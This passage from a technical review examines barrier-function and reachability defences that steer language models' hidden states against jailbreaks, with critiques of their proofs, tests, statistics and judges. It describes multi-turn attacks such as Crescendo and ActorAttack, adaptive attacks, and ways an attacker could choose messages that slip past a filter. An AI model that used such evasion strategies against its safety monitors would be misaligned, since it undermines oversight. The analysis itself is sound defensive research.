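A faster verifier would not settle which boundary is right. Vertovec and colleagues start with the system's equations, a safe set $S$ and a candidate barrier. The task is to prove that the barrier's own safe set lies inside $S$ and that the controller can keep the state there. For a robot, an engineer defines $S$ from the positions of the walls. For a language model, $S$ would have to be a mathematical description of the hidden states that lead to acceptable text, which is what the barrier was supposed to supply.

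One could define $S$ as the states from which the remaining layers produce a reply that the judge accepts. The verifier would then have to bound the rest of the language model, the sampler and a judge with 13 billion parameters. A successful proof would show only that the barrier agrees with the judge. In the "grandmother's special soup" example, a judge that fails to detect the code name accepts the recipe, so the proof would treat the state that produced it as safe.

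The same kind of bounds might show that a barrier keeps its sign within a small ball around one recorded hidden state, without dividing up the whole space. This check would reveal labelled examples that a tiny change moves across the boundary, but it would not show that the labels are correct.

### New topics, longer texts and other languages

Without a proof, the best evidence comes from tests on texts that differ from the training examples. The results for SaP show how much the choice of test can matter. Chen and colleagues used SaP to cut the average attack success rate to 0.3% on Llama2-7B and 3.3% on Ministral-8B. Tran and colleagues retrained it on their 320 behaviours and tested it on the 80 others. The rate rose from 6.1% to 6.9% on Llama2-7B and fell only from 51.2% to 23.9% on Ministral-8B.

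They attribute such differences to the stricter split, because some earlier tests included behaviours used in training. The comparison is imperfect because they were promoting a rival method and used a slightly different set of attacks. But BarrierSteer left only 0.8% on Ministral-8B with the same split, so a boundary learned on some harmful requests can work on others.

The WildGuardMix experiment tests whether barriers transfer between topics, using 80 prompts from each of 14 categories. Without steering, 22.8% of replies were harmful. With single-category barriers, the average fell to 4.7%. If harmful replies were evenly spread across categories, a barrier that worked perfectly on its own category and did nothing elsewhere would reduce the rate only to about 21%. The barriers must therefore respond to something the categories share, perhaps the difference between refusing and complying.

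Strong steering could also explain part of the effect. The experiment used $\alpha = 1$, a setting that cut Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on the MMLU exam from 56% to 38% in the HarmBench experiments. A model steered this strongly may write harmless text because it writes poorly. Tran and colleagues don't expect a barrier for one kind of harm to work perfectly on unrelated kinds, and they suggest training new barriers as developers discover new risks. This would help only with gaps that somebody has already found.

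A change of topic or language can also shift the scores without changing their order. Suppose a probe gives safe texts scores near $-2$ and unsafe texts scores near $2$, with the boundary at 0. If all scores are 2.5 higher in another language, the probe still ranks every unsafe text above every safe one, but it classifies both groups as unsafe. If the scores are 2.5 lower, it classifies both as safe. A barrier theorem depends on the exact position of zero, so ranking the texts correctly is not enough.

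Actual probes have this weakness. In the work on distilled models, a cut-off chosen on one dataset didn't transfer to another. LiSeCo's boundary between English and Spanish did not stop Gemma from writing French. Tran and colleagues leave multilingual and multi-turn tests to future work.

Long texts give a classifier more chances to be wrong. If a probe wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 5% of 512-token replies and in 86% of 20,000-token conversations. If the reconstruction of the dataset above is right, the training states came from the first 512 positions of each reply, so the barriers were not trained on hidden states from later positions.

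Anthropic's screening system can tolerate mistakes of this kind because a flag from its probes only triggers a second check. BarrierSteer has no second check and changes the hidden state as soon as any barrier turns negative. Probes that are good enough for screening may therefore not be good enough to define a constraint.

Steering also produces unfamiliar states. The correction follows the barrier's gradient, and researchers use the same kind of calculation to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. A correction could therefore raise the barrier's value without making the reply any safer. BarrierSteer's low attack success rates are evidence that this doesn't happen often, at least when an attacker ignores the defence. An attacker who knows about the barrier could search for prompts whose hidden states it wrongly classifies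 as safe, and the controller would then make no correction.

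## Can a constraint on the present state prevent harm later in a response or conversation?

A hidden state can be on the correct side of an accurate boundary and still lead to harmful text a few tokens later, just as a car heading towards a wall may already be going too fast to stop in time.

An attacker can spread a request to a chatbot over several messages. They might ask about the history of a poison, then the chemistry of its ingredients, then how a laboratory would combine them. Each answer may be acceptable by itself, and each makes the next question look like a natural continuation. A constraint that detects only harmful replies would not act before the last answer, if at all.

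### The point of no return

Control theory therefore distinguishes states that are unsafe now from states from which no allowed input can prevent failure. The backward reachable set contains both. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, a paper about robots, define it with a value function. With $b$ as before, it is

$$V(s) = \sup_{\text{controllers}}\;\inf_{t \ge 0}\; b(s_t).$$

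This is the lowest value that $b$ ever takes on the path from $s$, under the best possible controller. The backward reachable set consists of the states where $V(s) < 0$. The value function also satisfies the Bellman equation, which relates each state to the ones that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \min\big(b(s),\; \max_a V(\text{next state after action } a)\big).$$

In this example, a chatbot has six possible states. A controller can choose among the listed next states. Without a controller, the chatbot moves to the one in bold.

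| State | $b$ now | Next states | $V$ with the best controller | Lowest future $b$ with no controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: question about a poison | 2 | B, **C** | 2 | −2 |
| B: refusal | 3 | **B** | 3 | 3 |
| C: general background | 1 | B, **D** | 1 | −2 |
| D: promise to give the recipe | 1 | **E** | −2 | −2 |
| E: list of common ingredients | 1 | **F** | −2 | −2 |
| F: complete recipe | −2 | **F** | −2 | −2 |

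The calculation runs backwards from F. E leads only to F, so $V(E) = \min(1, -2) = -2$, and D gets the same value from E. From C, the controller can still choose B, so $V(C) = \min(1, \max(3, -2)) = 1$. Only F is unsafe now, but the backward reachable set also includes D and E. Enforcing $b \ge 0$ does not require the controller to choose B at C, and from D it can no longer avoid F.

The states with $V \ge 0$ form the largest set that a controller can make forward invariant. In the earlier example $\dot x = x + u$ with limited inputs, this set was the interval from $-0.5$ to $0.5$.

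For a real chatbot, the point of no return depends on which actions count. A program can stop the reply at any token, so it can block a recipe that hasn't yet appeared on the screen. If stopping counts as an action, harm can still be prevented from almost every state. The last column of the table is more useful to a developer, who needs to know when to intervene.

### Forecasting an offensive reply

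*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, September 2025) applied reachability to language models. Its method, BRT-Align, estimates the quantity in the last column. BRT stands for "backward reachable tube", which is the backward reachable set when failure at any time up to a deadline counts. Karnik and Bansal define the tube with the best controller, as in the fourth column, but compute the value without a controller.

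The state $z_t$ is the hidden state at layer 20 for the latest token. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks the most likely token, so that each state has exactly one successor. The single successor is an approximation even without random sampling, because the latest hidden state alone doesn't determine the next one.

To decide what counts as failure, they use a classifier for offensive language that learned from about 58 million tweets. If it gives the text so far a probability $c$ of being offensive, then $b = 0.5 - c$. They collect replies to prompts from BeaverTails, score each reply token by token, and train a neural network to reproduce values computed backwards from the last token:

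$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,b(z_t) + \gamma\,\min\big(b(z_t), V(z_{t+1})\big), \qquad \gamma = 0.99.$$

A simpler version labels every state with the score of the finished reply, much as BarrierSteer does. If a reply contains an insult but ends politely enough to get a good final score, only the recursive version gives the earlier states a low value.

The factor $\gamma$ limits how far ahead the forecast can reach. Suppose $b$ stays at 0.5, its highest value, until it falls to $-0.1$ at the last token. Each step back from the last token closes 1% of the remaining gap between $V$ and 0.5, so even a perfectly trained network gives a positive value more than 18 tokens before the end. If $b$ falls to $-0.5$ instead, the limit is 68 tokens.

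Karnik and Bansal tested five models on prompts from BeaverTails and two other collections, RealToxicity and UltraSafety. For Llama2-7B, they compared the forecasts with SaP and with RE-Control, an earlier method that learns to predict the quality of the finished reply:

| Method | Offensive replies flagged | Inoffensive replies not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align, recursive version | 98.5% | 75.0% |
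| BRT-Align, final-score version | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| SaP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |

The forecasts are much better than those of the other two methods. But only 14% of Llama2-7B's replies to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive. If the rates in the table apply there, the recursive version would flag about 354 of 1,000 replies, and 215 of those would be harmless. In theory, a state with $V \le 0$ inevitably leads to failure, but most replies flagged using the learned value would have been harmless.

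It is harder to tell how early the warnings come. Karnik and Bansal say the recursive version predicts harm 7 to 10 tokens ahead, but the averages they report, from 7.4 to 12.3, are positions of the first flagged token. Calculating the warning time would also require the position of the first offensive word.

### Steering away from the forecast

When $V$ is at or below a threshold, BRT-Align samples random vectors of length up to $R$, adds each to the hidden state, and keeps the result with the highest predicted value. This isn't necessarily the shortest sufficient correction, although Karnik and Bansal describe the change as minimal.

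The radius can be large. The table shows results for prompts that led to offensive replies without steering.

| Model | Replies made inoffensive, recursive version | The same, SaP | Radius $R$ | Length of the longest hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 12% | 100 | 80 |
| Llama2-7B | 73% | 19% | 120 | 3,024 |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 22% | 80 | 218 |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 30% | 120 | 117.5 |
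| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 40% | 4,000 | 14,144 |

In 1,536 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. If the program samples evenly from the ball, practically every correction on Qwen2-1.5B is longer than 99, which is longer than any hidden state recorded for that model. Such a correction may stop an offensive reply by overwriting much of the state's contents. In one published example, steering turned a violent passage into a question about how it feels to be a snowstorm.

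Steering also seems to have made some harmless replies offensive. The share of offensive replies on Qwen2-1.5B fell from 8.0% to 3.2% over all prompts. If steering had corrected 85% of the offensive replies and left the others alone, only about 1.2% would have remained. This comparison is rough because the two results come from different sets of training runs and average over three datasets.

The same tweet classifier supplied the training labels and scored the final replies. It detects offensive language, so it can miss harmful replies that are politely worded, such as a recipe for poison. UltraSafety contains 3,000 jailbreak prompts written as harmful instructions, yet the classifier rated only 0.4% to 4.1% of the unsteered replies as unsafe, a lower share than on either of the other collections. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that the classifier covers only one kind of harm, and they leave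 tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

### What a learned value function loses

In the six-state example, $V$ is exact. With thousands of dimensions, a neural network has to estimate it, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, note that the error "carries no preferred sign", so in rare situations the network can rate unsafe states as safe.

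These errors can also spread. Suppose a network gives state E the value 0.5 instead of $-2$. If training computes the value of D from that of E, D gets $\min(1, 0.5) = 0.5$. The controller then treats D as safe and may let the chatbot move there from C. Tabbara and colleagues require a robot's action to score above a small positive margin to allow for learning errors. A margin of 0.3 would not help here. A low average error during training also doesn't show that the largest error is below the margin.

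A learned function can still support a guarantee if it errs only in the cautious direction. Let $W$ be any function that satisfies

$$W(s) \le \min\big(b(s),\; \max_a W(\text{next state after } a)\big)$$

at every state. If $W(s) \ge 0$, then $b(s) \ge 0$, so the state is safe now. Some action also leads to a next state where $W$ is at least as high, so the controller can repeat the argument there. The function $W$ may underestimate the true value by any amount without invalidating this proof.

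Jang and Xiao train a robot's value function under an inequality of this kind and correct it with counterexamples found during training. For the guarantee to hold for a language model, someone would have to check the inequality at every hidden state and know which states can follow each one. The robotics paper *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025) says that its framework cannot currently give formal guarantees because the framework learns the value function.

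### What the most likely reply can hide

Assuming that the model always picks the most likely token causes a separate error. In the six-state example, suppose the chatbot moves from C to the refusal 90% of the time and to the promise 10% of the time. The most likely path is A, C, B, where the lowest future $b$ is 1, so the forecast is "safe" even though one reply in ten ends with the recipe.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured this effect on four models. For each of 100 harmful requests, they computed a tree of possible replies with at most two candidate tokens at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 beginnings. A language model judged which beginnings were harmful, and they added up the probabilities of those beginnings. All four models refused every request when they always picked the most likely token. The probability of a harmful beginning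 was 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models, but 21.1% for Mistral-7B.

The program calculates these probabilities without a learned value function, but only for continuations inside the tree. It discards unlikely tokens, and eight tokens show little more than how a reply begins. Kapoor and colleagues also sampled 100 full replies per prompt on a subset of 30 requests combined with jailbreak templates, and scored them with a different judge. Prompts whose replies began more harmfully in the tree also tended to produce more harmful full replies, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

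### A barrier for whole conversations

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat each turn of a conversation as one step. Their method, the neural barrier function, reads only text, so it also works with models whose hidden states are not accessible. An existing network converts each user message and each reply into a vector of 768 numbers. Call these vectors $u_k$ and $y_k$ at turn $k$. Two further networks, $f$ and $g$, then model the conversation:

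$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k), \qquad y_k \approx g(x_k, u_k), \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

The state $x_k$ summarises the conversation using only the user's messages. If the user writes the same messages in two conversations, the state is the same in both, even if the chatbot refuses the second question in one and answers it in the other. An attacker can build on the chatbot's replies, which the state doesn't record.

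A third network learns to predict how a judge, GPT-4o, would score the next reply on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is unsafe. Its output $r(x_{k-1}, u_k)$ is the probability of a 5 minus the probability of the most likely safe score. In this case, positive means unsafe. The barrier is the worst value of $r$ over the set $U_{k-1}$ of all "reasonable" next messages, plus a margin $\eta$:

$$\phi_k(x) = \max_{u \in U_{k-1}} r(x, u) + \eta.$$

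The theorem requires two conditions at every turn:

$$\phi_k(x_{k-1}) < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{u\in U_{k-1}} \phi_{k+1}\big(f(x_{k-1}, u)\big) < 0.$$

The constraint requires that no reasonable next message, and no reasonable message after that, lead to a reply with a predicted score of 5. This is reachability over two turns, with the worst-case user in place of the controller.

Because nobody can list all reasonable messages, Hu and colleagues assume that each message in their recorded attacks was the worst one possible for both the current turn and the next, which lets them train on the recorded messages alone. The data are 5,327 conversations from attempts to jailbreak GPT-3.5-turbo with four attack methods. One part of the loss penalises a wrong sign of $r$ at the current turn. Another trains the network to rate the following message as safe too, except near the end of a conversation.

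This exception is a guess about when it becomes too late to prevent harm. By default, training treats the last three turns as possibly too late. With that setting, one attack method succeeded against the filtered GPT-3.5-turbo 13.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% when the exception covered two turns and 19.5% when it covered four.

When the chatbot is in use, the program computes $r$ for the message the user has just sent, not the maximum over messages, and blocks the message if $r + \eta \ge 0$. So the filter classifies user messages, taking earlier messages into account.

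### Results and costs

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on 200 harmful requests, with up to eight turns for each attack. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| | No filter | $\eta = 0$ | $\eta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack succeeds | 60.0% | 21.0% | 3.5% |
| Crescendo succeeds | 56.5% | 48.5% | 26.0% |
| Opposite-day succeeds | 72.5% | 64.5% | 32.5% |
| Score on the MMLU exam | 87.0% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
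| Score for ordinary conversations (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 9.35 | 9.23 | 8.77 |

ActorAttack approaches its goal through harmless people or things connected with it, and Crescendo escalates step by step. With the larger margin, the filter cut all three success rates by more than half, but it also blocked about 28% of the exam questions that GPT-4o would have answered correctly. For four other models, it blocked 28% to 30% of such questions, as expected, since the filter checks the questions and not the model's answers.

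A shift of 0.001 has this large an effect even though the predictor's output ranges from $-1$ to $1$, so many ordinary questions must lie within 0.001 of the boundary. The loss probably causes this, since its penalty for a safe message drops to zero at the boundary, as in BarrierSteer.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested the filter independently on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the margin at zero. Over seven attack methods, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 50.6%. The results varied widely:

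| Attack | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% |

Miah and colleagues were promoting their own defence, which reached 14.5%, but their result for Crescendo agrees with the modest effect that Hu and colleagues found at the same margin. The training attacks included Crescendo but not ICON, so familiarity with an attack doesn't explain the differences. On harmless but sensitive prompts, the filter reduced the share that the chatbot answered fully from 93.2% to 82.5% in one collection and from 92.8% to 92.4% in another.

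### Invariant for which model, which score and which messages?

Hu and colleagues claim that their method achieves "invariant safety at each turn of dialogue", and they kept this wording in the abstract of the 2026 journal version. Their proof shows that safety is invariant for the learned model $f$, which they trained on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. They use the same $f$ to protect GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other models. If a user sends the same messages to all these models, the state is the same for each, however differently they reply.

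The score is also a prediction. One step of the proof infers that a reply is safe because the network assigns a higher probability to a safe label than to an unsafe one. That inference is valid only if the network never misclassifies an unsafe reply as safe on any reasonable message, and if GPT-4o's scores are right.

The proof covers the set of messages $U_{k-1}$, but training replaces this set with recorded attacks, on the assumption that they are the worst possible. That assumption fails if an attacker finds a more effective message. Hu and colleagues tested an adaptive version of Crescendo that generated three candidates for each message and sent the one with the highest $r$. It succeeded 43.5% of the time against the filtered GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 43.0% for the ordinary attack. But the filter is more likely to block a message with a high $r$, so an attacker trying to get past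 it would choose a harmful message with a low $r$. The test doesn't cover that strategy.

The theorem is also weaker than forward invariance in the usual sense, because its conditions must hold at every turn up to the last, not just at the first. If the predictions are right, the first condition alone implies that each reply is safe.

### How often does a state judged safe lead to harm?

To test whether a present constraint prevents later harm, one would measure

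$$P(\text{harmful text later} \mid \text{state judged safe now}).$$

Neither Karnik and Bansal nor Hu and colleagues report this probability, but their results allow a rough estimate. BRT-Align's recursive version missed 1.5% of Llama2-7B's offensive replies. With 14% of replies offensive, about 3 in 1,000 unflagged replies would be offensive. This is encouraging, but it applies to whole replies and unsteered states, with no attacker adapting to the monitor, and it relies on the same classifier that supplied the training labels.

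The attack success rates are a harsher measure of the neural barrier function. The filter never passes a blocked message to the chatbot, so each success means that a message judged safe led to a harmful reply. At a margin of zero, Crescendo succeeded on 48.5% of the requests on GPT-4o. The rate per message would be lower because an attack sends several messages for each request. The rate could be higher among conversations that the filter never interrupted, since the total behind the 48.5% includes attacks that failed because the filter blocked them.

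Steering makes the measurement harder because it produces states that weren't in the training data. Between 15% and 46% of the replies that were offensive without BRT-Align stayed offensive with it. The random search may have found no state with a high enough value in some of these cases, while in others it may have found one and the reply became offensive anyway. Only the second kind of failure shows that a state judged safe can lead to harm, and the published results don't separate the two.

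## How are the claims tested, and what do the tests show?

The theorems cover only the hidden states, so the evidence that these methods prevent harmful text comes from experiments. Researchers usually collect harmful requests, train the boundary on some of them and keep the rest for testing. They attack the defended model with the held-out requests, and a judge, normally another language model, decides which replies are harmful. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test, so researchers also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests and how well it does on standard benchmarks of general ability.

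BarrierSteer is a good main example because Tran and colleagues tested it on four models against both static and adaptive attacks and varied most of its settings.

### The set-up of BarrierSteer's tests

The test requests are the 80 HarmBench behaviours that Tran and colleagues kept out of training. Each was turned into prompts using nine attack methods. Six search automatically for wording that makes a model comply (AutoDAN, AutoPrompt, GBDA, GCG, PEZ and UAT). The other three are jailbreaks written by people, persuasive arguments, and the plain request. All nine are static, meaning that the prompts were produced without taking the defence into account.

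The appendix gives one test case per behaviour for each method, which would make 720 prompts, but the results suggest there were more. With 80 cases, each extra success raises the rate by 1.25 percentage points. The undefended models' rates move in steps of that size for six of the methods, but in steps of 0.25 points for GBDA, PEZ and the human-written jailbreaks, which requires 400 cases per method, or five per behaviour. The total would then be $6 \times 80 + 3 \times 400 = 1{,}680$ prompts per run, or 21 per behaviour, which is also the number that explains the size of the training set.

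The judge was HarmBench's own classifier, which also labelled the training data. The over-refusal test used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The main ability tests were MMLU and the school maths problems in GSM8K. The models always picked the most likely token, so each prompt got a single reply. Tran and colleagues trained the barriers several times from different random starts and averaged the results.

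### Results for static attacks

The table shows average attack success rates across the nine methods. "Reminder" is a simple defence that adds a few sentences to the prompt, telling the model to be responsible.

| Model | No defence | Reminder | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 12.9% | 8.0% | 0.00% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 0.83% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 3.2% | 6.9% | 1.28% |
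| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 9.1% | 5.4% | 0.66% |

BarrierSteer did best on all four models, usually by a wide margin. SaP did worse than the reminder on two of them. Tran and colleagues ran this rival method themselves, but they did check whether they had steered too weakly. On Gemma, they varied SaP's weight on violated constraints from 1 to 20, and the success rate stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%.

Some of the starting rates have little to do with clever attacks. Ministral-8B complied with 41% of the plain requests, compared with 2.5% for Llama2-7B. The static test on Ministral therefore partly measures whether a barrier can add refusals that the model's training left out. Adding them is useful, but easier than stopping an attacker who has already got past a well-trained model.

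On Ministral, the results also varied widely between runs. AutoDAN succeeded 6.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.53 points. If there were five runs, those figures fit only if AutoDAN failed completely in four and succeeded 32.5% of the time in the other, breaking 26 of the 80 behaviours. That rate is close to its average of 35.8% against SaP. A developer would install only one trained barrier, and would want to know beforehand whether it was like the four that stopped AutoDAN or the one that often didn't.

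The held-out behaviours make this a reasonable test of new topics, but not of new attack methods, because Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on replies to all nine methods. Chen and colleagues tested SaP on new methods, but partly on familiar behaviours. Neither static test shows what happens when an attacker combines a new request with a new method.

### Results for adaptive attacks

In the adaptive test, the attack searched for prompts while BarrierSteer was steering the model. The training data didn't include this attack either.

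| Model | Steering strength $\alpha$ | Static | Adaptive | Adaptive at $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1 | 0.00% | 53% (±23) | 73.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.1 | 0.83% | 19.6% | 61.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 0.1 | 1.28% | 1.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.01 | 0.66% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

On Gemma, the defence stopped every static attack but failed against about half of the adaptive ones. The last column shows results at the value of $\alpha$ that Tran and colleagues name for their main results. For three models, the reported figures instead match runs at $\alpha = 0.1$, and adaptive attacks succeeded much more often at the named value. The published comparisons of $\alpha$ values also use the test data, so if Tran and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from them, the best figures are somewhat optimistic.

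According to the BarrierSteer paper, the method still improves on the undefended models under adaptive attack and is at least competitive with other defences, but a near-zero success rate for static attacks should not be taken for absolute robustness. SaP's own tests had a similar outlier, an attack that broke Qwen2-1.5B every time.

Tran and colleagues don't state how many requests the adaptive test used, but the averages are consistent with 50 per run. Each run's success rate would then be a multiple of 2%, and such rates can produce every reported average except the Gemma figures, which look rounded. With 50 independent requests and a success rate of 53%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 7 points between runs. The observed standard deviation is 23 points, so some of the trained barriers were probably much better than others. With 50 requests per run, the good result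 for Llama2-7B would mean at most one success in each run. One success in 50 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 9%.

The gap between static and adaptive results may exist because the adaptive prompts took account of the defence, because they came from a method that was new to the barrier, or both. To separate these causes, one could run the same method against the undefended model and then try the resulting prompts on the defended one. If they worked nearly as well as the adaptive ones, the barrier's main problem would be unfamiliar attacks, and more varied training data might help.

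On Gemma, adaptive attacks succeeded between 53% and 73% of the time as $\alpha$ varied from 0.001 to 1, with no clear trend. On Qwen2-1.5B, the rate fell from 56.8% to 2.7% over the same range. The strength of a correction matters only if the controller makes one, so many successful prompts on Gemma may have produced hidden states that the barrier classified as safe. On Qwen2-1.5B, the barrier probably detected most attacks and only needed stronger corrections to stop them.

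### What stronger steering costs

Raising $\alpha$ is the obvious response to adaptive attacks. These are the results for the two models on which it helped most clearly:

| Model and $\alpha$ | Adaptive attacks succeed | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, 1.0 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |
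| Ministral-8B, 0.1 | 19.6% | 21.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Ministral-8B, 0.2 | 11.3% | 68.3% | 55.8% | 10.3% |
| Ministral-8B, 1.0 | 7.3% | 57.9% | 43.9% | 5.8% |

Doubling $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 on Ministral stopped about 8 more attacks in every 100, but it also tripled refusals of harmless prompts and left the model unable to solve most of the maths problems it could solve before. At $\alpha = 1$, Qwen2-1.5B refused about 192 of the 250 harmless prompts, so its low attack success rate is weak evidence that the barrier separates dangerous requests from harmless ones.

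The barrier may not have caused the drop in Qwen2-1.5B's GSM8K score. The model solved 24.94% of the problems without steering and 12.95% with BarrierSteer at its main setting. But it also solved only 13.03% at $\alpha = 0.001$, where its MMLU score was unchanged, and in the February version of the paper SaP and two fixed-direction steering methods gave between 12.4% and 13.1%. Four different methods are unlikely to lower the score by nearly the same amount by coincidence. A difference in how Tran and colleagues ran the steered and unsteered tests seems more plausible, especially since the other three models lost less than two points at their main settings.

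At moderate settings, Gemma's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and tests of instruction-following, truthfulness and graduate-level science stayed within a point of the originals. BarrierSteer also adds little delay. Qwen2-1.5B took 35.3 seconds to answer the plain HarmBench requests without steering, 39.4 with BarrierSteer and 102.1 with SaP, which runs an optimisation whenever it steers.

### Combining 14 barriers

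In a further experiment on Qwen2-1.5B, Tran and colleagues tested how to combine separately trained barriers, one for each category of harm in WildGuardMix. They compared three ways of using the barriers and repeated the comparison with linear barriers in place of neural networks. When the model was not steered, the judge rated 255 of its 1,120 replies to held-out prompts (22.8%) as harmful.

| Constraints used for each correction | Neural-network barriers | Linear barriers |
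|---|---|---|
| The two most violated | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| All 14, handled separately | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| All 14, merged into one with $\kappa = 0.01$ | 0.9% | 2.9% |

The best combination left about 10 harmful replies. Using only the two most violated constraints was worse than using any single barrier, the weakest of which left 6.6%. Raising two barriers may lower others, and the controller can select a different pair at each token.

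For the merged barrier, the harmful share rose from 0.9% at $\kappa = 0.01$ to 4.3% at $\kappa = 1$ and 7.6% at $\kappa = 50$, even though a large $\kappa$ represents the 14 constraints more accurately. This may be because the corrections are much larger at small $\kappa$. Tran and colleagues report no over-refusal or ability scores for this experiment, so we can't tell whether lowering $\kappa$ also led to more needless refusals or worse answers.

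Neural network barriers did better than linear ones under every rule. But the comparison used the same approximate update for all the barriers, so it didn't test the main advantage of a linear boundary, which is that a controller can project a state exactly onto the safe side, as LiSeCo does.

### What zero failures can support

Gemma's static result of 0.00% doesn't mean that the true failure rate is zero. If each attack succeeds with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

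$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore use $3/n$ as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when none of the tests fail.

The difficulty lies in choosing $n$. The 1,680 prompts are variations on 80 requests, and the repeated runs use the same prompts again. The bound depends on what one treats as an independent trial:

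| Independent unit | $n$ | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt in each of five runs | 8,400 | 0.04% |
| Every prompt | 1,680 | 0.18% |
| Every behaviour | 80 | 3.7% |
| Every attack method | 9 | 28% |

The last two rows use the exact formula because $3/n$ is slightly too high when $n$ is small. Which row to use depends on the question. For how often the same nine methods would break Gemma on a new harmful request, the relevant sample is the 80 behaviours. The data then can't rule out that at least one of the 21 prompts would work on one new request in 27. For how often a new attack method would work, the sample is at most nine, and those nine aren't a random sample of all possible methods.

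The bound also covers only attacks drawn the same way as the test cases. An adaptive attacker uses the defended model's replies to choose the next prompt, which changes the distribution that $p$ refers to. Gemma's failure rate could therefore be below 0.2% for prompts like those in the static test and still be 53% for prompts an attacker selected because they work.

Even the optimistic figures offer little assurance against a persistent attacker. If the true failure rate were 0.18%, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. To support a failure rate below one in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. Automated tests could run that many prompts, but finding 300,000 truly different requests would be much harder.

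### How far can the judge be trusted?

All of these rates count the replies that the judge flagged. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with the majority vote of human readers on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation data. Of the replies that a dedicated safety classifier flagged, 83.5% were harmful according to the human vote (its precision). The classifier flagged 97.4% of the replies that the human vote found harmful (its recall).

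With these error rates, a judge that flags 1,000 replies would be wrong about 165 of them and would miss about 22 harmful ones, so the true number of harmful replies would be 857. Three general chat models that served as judges had similar or better precision, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so they would have caught between 51 and 557 of the 857. One can't compare attack success rates from two papers without checking that they used the same judge. Conclusions within a single paper can also depend on the judge. When *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) repeated an analysis with a different judge, GPT-4o, the classification agreed with the original in 8 of the 11 test conditions that could be compared.

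Tran and colleagues chose a dedicated classifier, which looks like the better type. If it tends to flag harmless replies from a compliant model but not plain refusals, that error makes the rates for the undefended models somewhat too high and slightly exaggerates the improvement. It wouldn't change the ranking in the static tests, where the differences are large.

When the measured rate is zero, harmful replies that the judge missed are a more serious worry. A recall of 0.974 on ordinary replies would raise the $3/n$ bound by less than 3%, but steered replies may be unlike ordinary ones. A steered reply might open with a refusal and then give the recipe in broken sentences, and nobody has published the judge's recall on such text. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* also shows that a capable attacker can fool the judge. Simple changes of framing reversed at most 6.7% of the dedicated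 classifier's correct verdicts, but an attack with access to its weights reversed 21 out of 30.

People could check this with modest effort by reading a random sample of the replies that the judge marked safe. If they read 300 and found none harmful, they could use the same formula to conclude that less than 1% of the replies marked safe were harmful, for attacks of the same kind.

Judge errors could make the adaptive results look worse than they are. Suppose the search stops as soon as the judge reports a success, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If the errors are independent, 100 attempts on one request have a 63% chance of producing a false success even when every reply is harmless. A person would have to read the replies counted as successes to tell how many of Gemma's 53% were real.

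### Which link failed when the text was harmful?

BarrierSteer's program evaluates the barriers at every token, so it could record whether the hidden state was on the safe side each time the judge labeled a reply harmful. This would be the most direct test of the theory, but the published results don't include it.

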